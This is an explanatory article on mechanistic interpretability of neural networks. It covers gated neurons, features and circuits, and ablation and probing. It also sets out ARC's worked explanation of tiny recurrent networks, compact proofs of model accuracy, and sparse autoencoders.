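# Mechanistic explanations of neural networks: how they are produced and tested, and why complete ones are rare

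## What is a mechanistic explanation of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A training process, not a programmer, sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The language model behind a typical chatbot has billions of weights.

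A mechanistic explanation describes how the internal parts of a neural network produce its output, precisely enough that someone can test the explanation by changing those parts. The field that looks for these explanations is called mechanistic interpretability. A researcher who has a network's weights can read every intermediate number exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part at will, none of which a neuroscientist can do with a brain. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, this low-level knowledge does not amount to an understanding of the system.

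### What a network is made of

A network computes in layers, each of which works on the results of earlier ones. A neuron is a single unit of a layer that takes in many numbers and outputs one, called its activation. Activations vary with the input, while the weights do not change after training.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer of the network adds something to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The parts of the network can only add to the stream, so they remove something from it by adding its negative.

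Attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. At each token, a head scores the tokens up to that point for relevance and adds a mixture of information from the high-scoring ones to the current token's vector. Neurons are in separate blocks, called MLP layers, which process each token's vector independently. After the last layer, the network compares the final vector with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the probability it assigns to that token coming next.

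Most recent open language models use gated neurons, which have three weight vectors each. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the arithmetic, leaving aside small constant terms that some models lack anyway. Write x for the residual stream at one token, rescaled to a standard size. Then:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_in · x

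activation = Swish(g) × u

amount added to the residual stream = activation × w_out

The dot in the first two lines is the dot product, which measures how far x points along a given weight vector. Swish(g) is g / (1 + e^(−g)). It is almost equal to g when g is large and positive, and almost zero when g is large and negative, so g acts as a gate on u. If g = 4 and u = 2, the activation is about 7.9, and the neuron adds 7.9 times w_out. If u is −2 instead, it subtracts the same amount. If g = −4 and u = 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is −0.14. Because w_out is the same in every case, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a push in a fixed direction, with a size that depends on the context.

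For example, in one neuron near the top of the open model OLMo-7B, w_gate and w_in both respond to signs that the next word will be "well", and w_out makes "well" more probable. When Gerstner and Schütze ran 20 million tokens of training text through the model, the neuron's strongest positive activation came on the "Oh" of "Oh, well". Its w_gate and w_in are roughly perpendicular, so each picks up different evidence, and a large positive activation needs both. The two vectors were also close to perpendicular in most neurons across the 12 models in the study.

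When g is slightly negative, Swish dips below zero, reaching about −0.28 at its lowest, and earlier researchers often treated these values as zero. In the same model, Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron whose weights mostly make it suppress the word "again". After words like "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, g is slightly negative, so the sign flips and the neuron strengthens "again" instead. An explanation that ignored the dip would get the direction of this effect wrong.

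### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents somewhere in its activations. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example of both in an image classifier. The network was trained only to name the object in a picture, but it learned to detect features such as windows, wheels and car bodies. Connections between these detectors and a car detector formed a circuit for recognising cars. Some writers also use "feature" for the neuron or direction that represents the property, but here it means the property itself.

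Many neurons seem not to stand for a single feature, so cataloguing them one by one may not be enough to explain a network. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years the leading account was superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic cases.

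Neurons are hard to explain partly because a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs yet make the same contribution each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

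Ablation means removing a part's contribution and measuring what changes. The researcher sets the part's activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. The note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes a 2018 experiment in which Bau and colleagues switched off chosen neurons in an image generator, and objects such as trees or windows disappeared from the pictures. This is much better evidence that those neurons help to draw trees than finding that they are active whenever trees appear.

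### Why a test score, a probe or a heat map is not enough

Behavioural tests record which outputs follow from which inputs, but they cannot show how the network produces those outputs, because different procedures can give identical answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add 9 and 5, then subtract 12. The network got the same answers using a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which represents numbers as waves, and the researchers who discovered this strategy understood it only in retrospect.

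A network's behaviour can still provide evidence about its mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that odd failures and edge cases can narrow down which procedure a network uses, much as a teacher can tell from a pupil's subtraction mistakes which rule the pupil has got wrong.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may never use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a stricter standard for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, removing that information must damage the network's performance, and copying it in from another input must make the network process the current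 input as though it had the property. A successful probe establishes only the first condition, and testing the other two requires intervening on the activations.

Input-attribution maps highlight the pixels or words that contributed most to one decision. According to Sharkey and colleagues, these maps came from asking why a model made a particular decision, whereas mechanistic researchers ask how it solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues note that some image classifiers recognise fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding them. A good attribution map would highlight the fingers, but it would not show what the network computes from them or how it would classify a fish on a plate.

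### A definition in four words

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. These terms come from the philosophy of science.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, which in a language model turns text into probabilities for the next token. It does not cover search tools, sampling rules or the rest of the product. An account that relies on reading the model's written-out reasoning is not a model-level explanation.

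An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a proper sequence of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is tungsten" refers to something real but isn't causal-mechanistic, because it gives no steps. "The rod got longer because metals expand when heated" isn't either, because it only cites a law. The mechanism is that heated atoms vibrate harder and so sit further apart on average.

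An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. For a neural network, that observation can be of its internal activations. An explanation might predict every output correctly and still be false because the activations differ from what it implies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation's outputs match the network's, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too.

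The word "ontic" is contentious because it is hard to know whether a feature is really there or is just a convenient summary of the numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at each layer and holds up under intervention, it would be a miracle for its parts to be fictions. They concede that the statistical tests in use may be far too weak to support that conclusion. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the real one. The disagreement has little effect on what counts as evidence, because on either view a researcher has to show that the proposed parts play the causal role assigned to them.

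### Gears

Researchers often call a good mechanistic explanation "gears-level". The phrase comes from *Gears in understanding* (Valentine, 2017), a post about what separates understanding from knowing facts. If a closed box has a gear showing at each end, you can't tell which way the right gear will turn when you turn the left one. Once you take off the lid and see how the gears in between mesh, you can work out the only direction it can turn.

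Valentine gives the example of two pupils adding 25 and 18. One carries the 1 because the teacher said to. The other knows that 5 and 8 make a ten and three ones, and that the ten must be added to the other tens. Both get 43, but the first pupil can easily imagine a world where the sum works without carrying, and couldn't recover the rule after forgetting it. The second can't imagine that world and could work out the rule again. Valentine draws three tests of a model from this: how much else you learn if it proves wrong, whether one piece could be different while the rest stays true, and whether you could work out a forgotten piece from the others.

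The same tests apply to the explanation of the "well" neuron. "It fires on 'Oh'" is the kind of fact the first pupil knows. Once the formula is added, the facts constrain one another. If you forget whether w_out points towards "well" or away from it, you can work out that it points towards it, because the activation is positive and the neuron makes "well" more probable. The formula also predicts that reversing w_out alone would make the neuron lower the probability of "well" wherever it used to raise it. Reversing w_in as well would change nothing, because the two minus signs cancel. Anyone with the weights can check these predictions in an afternoon.

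Valentine treats how gears-like a model is as a matter of degree and as separate from truth, since a model's parts can interlock even when the model is wrong. A gears-like explanation of a neural network should therefore be sharply testable, but researchers still have to test it.

### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues break the work of explaining a network into three steps, which they say apply equally to an engine or a piece of software. Researchers first divide the network into parts (decomposition). They then propose what makes each part active and what its activity causes later in the network (description). Finally, they test those proposals (validation), and when one fails, they must revise either the description or the choice of parts.

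The obvious parts of a neural network are its neurons, attention heads and layers. According to the review, all of these are poor units to divide a network into, and much of the field has instead used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. Some researchers instead start with a human concept and search the network for something that matches it. This is quicker, but it can only find concepts they already had.

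Validation is the easiest step to skip. Gerstner and Schütze chose their example neurons because they were easy to interpret, left ablation experiments for later, and presented their readings only as possible interpretations. Their account of the "well" neuron includes the first two steps but not validation.

### Partial and complete

This explanation is also partial, because it covers one neuron among hundreds of thousands and leaves out how earlier layers put the evidence for "well" into the residual stream. Most published explanations are partial in this way, covering only some of a network's parts or one of its behaviours. Most of them would not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement of a causal chain without gaps if it were applied strictly.

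A complete explanation accounts for all of a network's performance on a stated set of inputs, to a stated precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. A rough explanation may be enough for steering or monitoring a model, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires a much more precise one.

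A complete and exact explanation of a network's output on a single input is easy to produce. Writing down every multiplication the network performs gives a formal proof that this input leads to this output. But the proof is as long as the computation itself and covers only that input. A useful complete explanation must therefore be much shorter than the computation it explains and hold across many inputs.

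A partial explanation doesn't show whether what it leaves out matters. Suppose an explanation reproduces a network's answers on 95 of 100 inputs. The five mismatches could be noise, or they could come from a second mechanism that determines the network's answers on inputs the researcher didn't think to try.

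## What does a complete explanation look like?

Researchers have come closest to complete explanations in very small networks. *AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (trained weights). The networks have learned simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes its researchers more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters, but they do not fully understand one with 432, despite a lot of work.

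Others had aimed at full explanations before. In 2023 a team worked out the wave-based strategy that the small transformer uses for modular addition. The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand. On a clock, turning the hand through one angle and then the other gives the right answer even when the sum goes past 12. Researchers have also tried to explain networks that check whether brackets match and networks that carry out group operations, which generalise addition. They later disagreed about how the group-operation networks work.

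For ARC, an explanation amounts to a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for the network's accuracy deduced from its weights without running it on examples. (Strictly, the figure should be for the loss, the penalty that training reduces, but the two are closely related.) Naming the algorithm isn't enough, because you can't learn from the name how often the trained network gets the answer wrong. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. If a network has to choose among ten positions, "10%" is a mechanistic estimate that you can make without looking at the weights.

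### A network with ten weights

The networks that find the second-largest number are recurrent. They read the list one number at a time and, after each, update a small set of neurons called the hidden state. For numbers x₀, x₁ and so on, and a hidden state h:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

scores = W_oh hₙ

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. W_hi brings in the new number, W_hh carries over the old state, and W_oh converts the final state into one score per position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. A network with d neurons and n input numbers has d + d² + nd weights, so one with two neurons and two input numbers has 10.

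When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network fails on about one in 13,000 test pairs drawn from the standard normal distribution. A complete explanation has to account for these failures as well as the successes.

The first step is to tidy up the weights. If you double the weights coming into a neuron and halve those going out, the network computes exactly the same thing, because ReLU doubles when its input does. ARC's researchers rescaled both neurons in this way until the input weights were +1 and −1. The other weights then had a simple pattern (semicolons separate the rows):

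W_hi = [+1; −1]

W_hh = [−p, q; r, −s], where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1

W_oh = [+, −; −, +]

Call the neurons A and B. After the first number, A holds x₀ if x₀ is positive, B holds −x₀ if it is negative, and the other neuron is at zero. After the second number:

if x₀ is positive, A = ReLU(x₁ − p x₀) and B = ReLU(r x₀ − x₁)

if x₀ is negative, A = ReLU(x₁ − q x₀) and B = ReLU(s x₀ − x₁)

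So A roughly measures how far the second number exceeds the first, and B roughly measures how far it falls short. Because of the signs in W_oh, A raises the score for position 0 and B raises the score for position 1. This is correct because when the second number is larger, the smaller one is in position 0.

Each pair of numbers can be plotted as a point on a plane, with x₀ across and x₁ up. The network has no constant terms, so its neurons switch on and off only along straight lines from the origin, which divide the plane into six wedges. Within each wedge, the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is a linear formula, a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive. The network is correct when this difference is positive below the diagonal x₀ = x₁ and negative above it.

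In four of the wedges only one neuron is on at the end, and the answer is always right. For example, if x₀ is positive and x₁ is less than p x₀, then A is off and B is on, so the network picks position 1. Position 1 does hold the smaller number, because p is at most 1.

The remaining two wedges, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative, contain the diagonal. Here both neurons are on and push the scores in opposite directions, so the answer depends on which pushes harder. If a₀ and a₁ were equal, the formula would change sign exactly on the diagonal and the network would never be wrong. In the trained network they are equal only to within about 1 part in 2,048.

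All the errors therefore lie in two thin slivers between the diagonal and the line where the network changes its answer. At 45 degrees, a slope that is off by 1/2,048 tilts the line by half as much, 1/4,096 of a radian. The two slivers together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. A normally distributed pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

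The explanation also shows how to repair the network. If p, q, r and s are set to 1, and every output weight is set to +1 or −1 with its sign unchanged, the network just subtracts one number from the other. For example, suppose the input is 3 followed by 5. After the 3, A is 3 and B is 0. After the 5, A is ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2 and B is ReLU(3 − 5) = 0. The scores are 2 for position 0 and −2 for position 1, so the network answers position 0, which is where the 3 is. With these weights, the two wedges along the diagonal are gone and accuracy is exactly 100%.

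### Grading the estimate

ARC grades mechanistic estimates in two ways. The simpler one compares them with random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the mistakes. The better method is the one with the smaller squared error for the same amount of computation. When the error rate is 1 in 13,000, a thousand samples will usually contain no mistakes. Matching the estimate above would take tens of thousands of samples, whereas the deduction took a handful of operations.

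A single estimate could be close by luck, so a method has to match sampling on average. The best test uses many networks that started training from different random weights. A test that needs less compute uses copies of a single network with noise added to their weights.

Sampling is hard to beat because it works on any network and requires no understanding of it. Even so, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, proposed the matching sampling principle, which is roughly the conjecture that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the network, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of compute. They care about this because sampling gives almost no information about how often a catastrophic failure will happen if the failure is too rare to appear in the sample.

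ARC's second standard, surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences that an explanation relies on, measured in bits. A yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds one bit, and a coincidence with odds of 1 in 2,048 adds 11. Any surprise that remains given the explanation is also added to the total. ARC claims that a network is fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Picking out one possibility in 2⁴⁰ takes 40 bits of optimisation. If an explanation relies on more coincidences than training could have arranged one by one, some of them must have a common cause that the explanation leaves out.

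For the network with ten weights, the bill is:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four outer wedges
- 22 bits for the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the two wedges along the diagonal, at 11 bits each

That makes about 40 bits. The rescaling and the algebra are free, since they would work for any weights, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. (The 4 bits look like a double count. In each outer wedge the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is just p, q, r or s, and the first item already covers whether these are above or below 1. But 36 bits would lead to the same conclusion.)

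Nobody has measured how many bits training used, so the comparison rests on a judgement. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal to get so few errors, which would account for the largest item in the bit count. On that basis, ARC is "relatively comfortable" in claiming a full understanding.

Neither standard requires the explanation to be understandable to a person. An algorithm might produce an excellent estimate that doesn't help anyone understand the network. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

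### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking the wedges one at a time is brute force, which is practical only because there are six. For each number added to the list, every neuron can again be either on or off, so the number of regions grows exponentially. The method then fails by both standards. Checking all the regions soon takes more computation than sampling. Each region also adds to the surprise, until the total exceeds the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the most that training could have used. Such an explanation could be true and cover every case, but it would not count as understanding by ARC's standard.

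The network with 32 parameters has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers thought even this network was too deep for pure brute force. It has several approximate symmetries, which they used to reduce both the computation and the surprise. Their two estimates use different symmetries and different amounts of computation, and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. The researchers are less sure than before that this counts as full understanding. They also built an improved version of the network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

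The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. For this network, the researchers stopped working through regions and looked for features in the hidden state. They explained five of the 16 neurons.

Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far, ignoring anything below zero. After rescaling, they follow these rules approximately:

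new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(new number − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Suppose the list starts 2, 5, 3. After the 2, neuron 2 holds 0 and neuron 4 holds 2. After the 5, they hold 2 and 3, and after the 3, they hold 5 and 0. Neuron 2 always holds the record before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't.

Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the record. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, but neuron 6 leaves the number just before the latest out of the record, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because if you leave out the largest number, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC's researchers hand-built a network that uses 22 neurons to compute all ten, and it is right 99% of the time.

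But the trained network has only 16 neurons, and the researchers could not match most of them to neurons in their own design. Most of the 11 unexplained neurons are densely connected to the others, so there is no small group to study separately. The explanations of the other five are approximate, with larger errors for more complicated neurons. The researchers could therefore explain only part of how the network works, and they could not adequately estimate how accurate that explanation was.

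Building a network that does a task is much easier than explaining one that training has produced. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), language models wrote the weights of small transformers directly. Descriptions of at most 200 words were enough to rebuild all 13 networks for algorithmic tasks, and every rebuilt network scored 100%. The networks in AlgZoo lack the explanation that comes with a designed network, because training produced them.

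ARC set an open challenge to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling at estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy. It would consider such a method a major breakthrough. Two readers soon posted partial attempts. One of them described four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fitted the data with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, and had not looked at ten of the other neurons.

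The second reader, Keane, found that the network still gets every answer right if you replace all the inputs except the two largest with zeros. Ablating almost any neuron badly damaged its accuracy, so the network also needs the neurons that ARC had not explained. Someone replied by asking whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

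Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step after a large input. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so the steps after the second of the two large numbers can be combined into a single matrix, with a different matrix for each placement of the two numbers. This replaces the neurons' on-off behavior with linear algebra, but it still doesn't estimate how often the network is right.

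As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution, with or without AI agents. This is weak evidence about how hard the problem is, because there is little sign that many people have tried.

### Proof as a standard

A formal proof can establish a minimum for a network's accuracy, whereas an estimate may be too high or too low. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to test how good an explanation is. You can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input. If you understand how the network works, you should be able to prove a minimum close to that accuracy with much less computation.

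The team trained 151 networks, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. This task is called Max-of-K, with K equal to 4. Each network was a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The team interpreted one of these networks and then confirmed with measurements that the others work the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. A number larger by two therefore gets about 12 times the attention, and the largest number usually dominates the result. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers ablated the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, accuracy changed by no more than about 0.01 percentage points.

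Each proof combines a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is essentially the amount of arithmetic in the computation. Proving that a network is right at least 0% of the time takes no arithmetic, while the brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million.

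The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, a "cubic" proof and 100 variants of a still shorter one. The cubic proof relies on a property of this kind of transformer. If the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them. The work therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position, instead of the fifth power.

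The sub-cubic proofs also use the explanation of the attention head. Some of them treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. The proofs have to assume that anything the explanation leaves out takes whichever values would reduce accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
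|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column is the researchers' measure of how much they don't understand. It counts the numbers you would still have to find by observation if you knew only what the proof assumes. A brute-force proof assumes nothing, so you would have to record 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total.

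Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Copying was the step the researchers could not shorten, and they also lacked a full account of how the weights carry it out. Both findings suggest that understanding the model makes a proof shorter.

Some proofs assume that attention scores vary only with the size of the number attended to, which is closer to the truth in some of the 151 networks than in others. Where this assumption was more faithful to the network, proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees, although the relationship was loose (an R² of 0.41 in the clearest case). Proof length and the tightness of the guarantee can therefore be used to test an explanation, regardless of how convincing it sounds. So far the evidence comes from one toy task, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

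The sub-cubic guarantee is also far below the true accuracy. Part of the gap depends on how the proof handles worst cases. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of a sum of two terms that both depend on the same input number. Minimizing each term separately can give a result lower than the sum can actually go, because the number might be 7 in one term and 40 in the other. The researchers used a trick to avoid much of this error, and without it the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

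They had no such trick for what they call compounding structureless errors. The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices. You can approximate the finished table by its one main pattern with little error. Approximating each matrix separately, without multiplying them out in full, would take less computation, and each of those errors is also small. But nobody knows a short reason why the small errors don't build up when the matrices combine. The proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, so its limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless.

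Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, this kind of proof will get harder as networks get deeper, even for researchers who understand all of the network's structure. They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst case.

### Estimates when the weights are noise

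ARC's mechanistic estimates are a relaxation of this kind. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) had already looked for an estimate of accuracy, rather than a guaranteed minimum, for a network that finds the largest of several numbers. ARC has since worked mainly on untrained networks with random weights.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks without running them on any inputs. They described the input distribution by its cumulants and worked out how each layer changes them. The first cumulants are the averages of the activations, the second are their variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants generally makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more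 computation.

For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by between 10 and 100 with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The method did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would do worse than guessing zero. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) develops similar methods for several mathematical problems, which also involve random components and no learning.

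These results don't yet apply to the networks in AlgZoo, whose weights are not random. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the project to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and training is the inductive step, and expects the inductive step to be much harder. Wu and colleagues found a hint of why when they trained a small network to imitate a random one, using their estimates in place of samples. Their method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights.

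The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to handle trained networks by following their training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes monitoring a network as it learns, detecting each new piece of structure, and passing this on to the estimator as advice. The estimator could then treat the rest of the weights as random. In June 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimates for trained networks as a challenge "even for tiny models".

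That contest invited anyone to improve on ARC's methods for random networks, with or without language models. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to the organisers' announcement, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *predicting a network without running*, the entrant jamesrahenry reports one team's calculation that the standard formula method would have come about fifth even if all its approximations had been perfect. Depth was therefore a serious obstacle even though the networks had no learned structure to explain. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

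Another problem with the standard is that "mechanistic" has only an informal definition. ARC hoped to get around this with a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by at least a small margin. Researchers or AI systems could then have looked for mechanistic methods by looking for methods that beat sampling by that margin. In December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the original matching sampling principle.

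Even if the stronger conjecture had been true, outperforming random sampling would not have shown that a method was mechanistic. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their samples more evenly than random sampling does, often outperform it by a similar margin without explaining anything about the network. A researcher still has to examine how a method reaches its estimate to tell whether it deduced the answer from the weights or just chose its samples well.

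## Should an explanation be written in neurons, learned features or weights?

The explanation of the ten-weight network uses neurons as its parts, which was easy because there were only two. A language model has hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons, and anyone explaining the model must first decide what to count as a part. A bad choice makes the explanation long, though not false. Suppose a network spreads one simple feature over 50 neurons, and each of those neurons also helps with ten other features. An explanation written in neurons then needs 50 complicated entries to describe the feature, while one written in features could describe it in a line.

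Between about 2023 and 2025, most researchers wrote their explanations in learned features. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons, while others tried to split up the weights. The interpretability company Goodfire published leading work on both neurons and weights that year.

### Five features in two neurons

The case for learned features starts from superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to store five features. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 72 degrees from the next, like the corners of a regular pentagon:

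feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (0.31, 0.95)

feature 3: (−0.81, 0.59)

feature 4: (−0.81, −0.59)

feature 5: (0.31, −0.95)

If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0). The network checks for each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. This gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. If the network then subtracts 0.31 from each result and applies ReLU, feature 1 comes out at 0.69 and the others at zero. Two neurons can therefore store five features without confusion, as long as only one is present at a time.

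When features 1 and 3 are both present, the activations add up to (0.19, 0.59). The same calculation now gives 0.31 for feature 2 and zero for all the others, so the output shows a feature that is absent and misses both that are present. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of the same error with words, in which a network that activates "dog" and "heart" together may treat the result as "apple". Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together.

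In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks of this kind, and for some sizes the features formed regular polygons. In the pentagon, the first neuron is active for all five features. If large networks work this way too, that would help explain why their neurons look confusing. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and looked for the feature directions instead.

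### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find these directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. It takes a vector of activations x and computes a much longer list of numbers f, called latents, from which it rebuilds x as well as it can. In the simplest version:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

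Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The first term of the loss penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many latents at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Without the second term, the problem would have no unique solution, because five directions can be combined in infinitely many ways to produce the same two numbers. For example, the activations (1, 0) equal feature 1 at strength 1, or features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. The second term is λ for feature 1 alone and 3.24λ for features 2 and 5, so training favours feature 1. After training, researchers look at the text on which each latent is active and try to work out what the latent represents.

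An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how a layer changed them. A transcoder has nearly the same equations, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Researchers can replace the layer with the transcoder and follow the computation from latent to latent. A per-layer transcoder replaces only one layer, while each latent in a cross-layer transcoder can also add to the residual stream at later layers. Many newer versions drop the penalty on f and keep only the most active latents.

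### What goes wrong with learned features

The penalty distorts the reconstruction even when the directions are right. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the SAE gives it strength f, the SAE minimises (1 − f)² + λf, and the best value of f is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, f is 0.9, which is 10% too weak.

Reconstruction errors that look small when measured by the increase in a model's loss can be equivalent to a large cut in its training compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made it no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Reducing the loss takes more compute as training progresses, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, possibly including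 the ones a researcher needs, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

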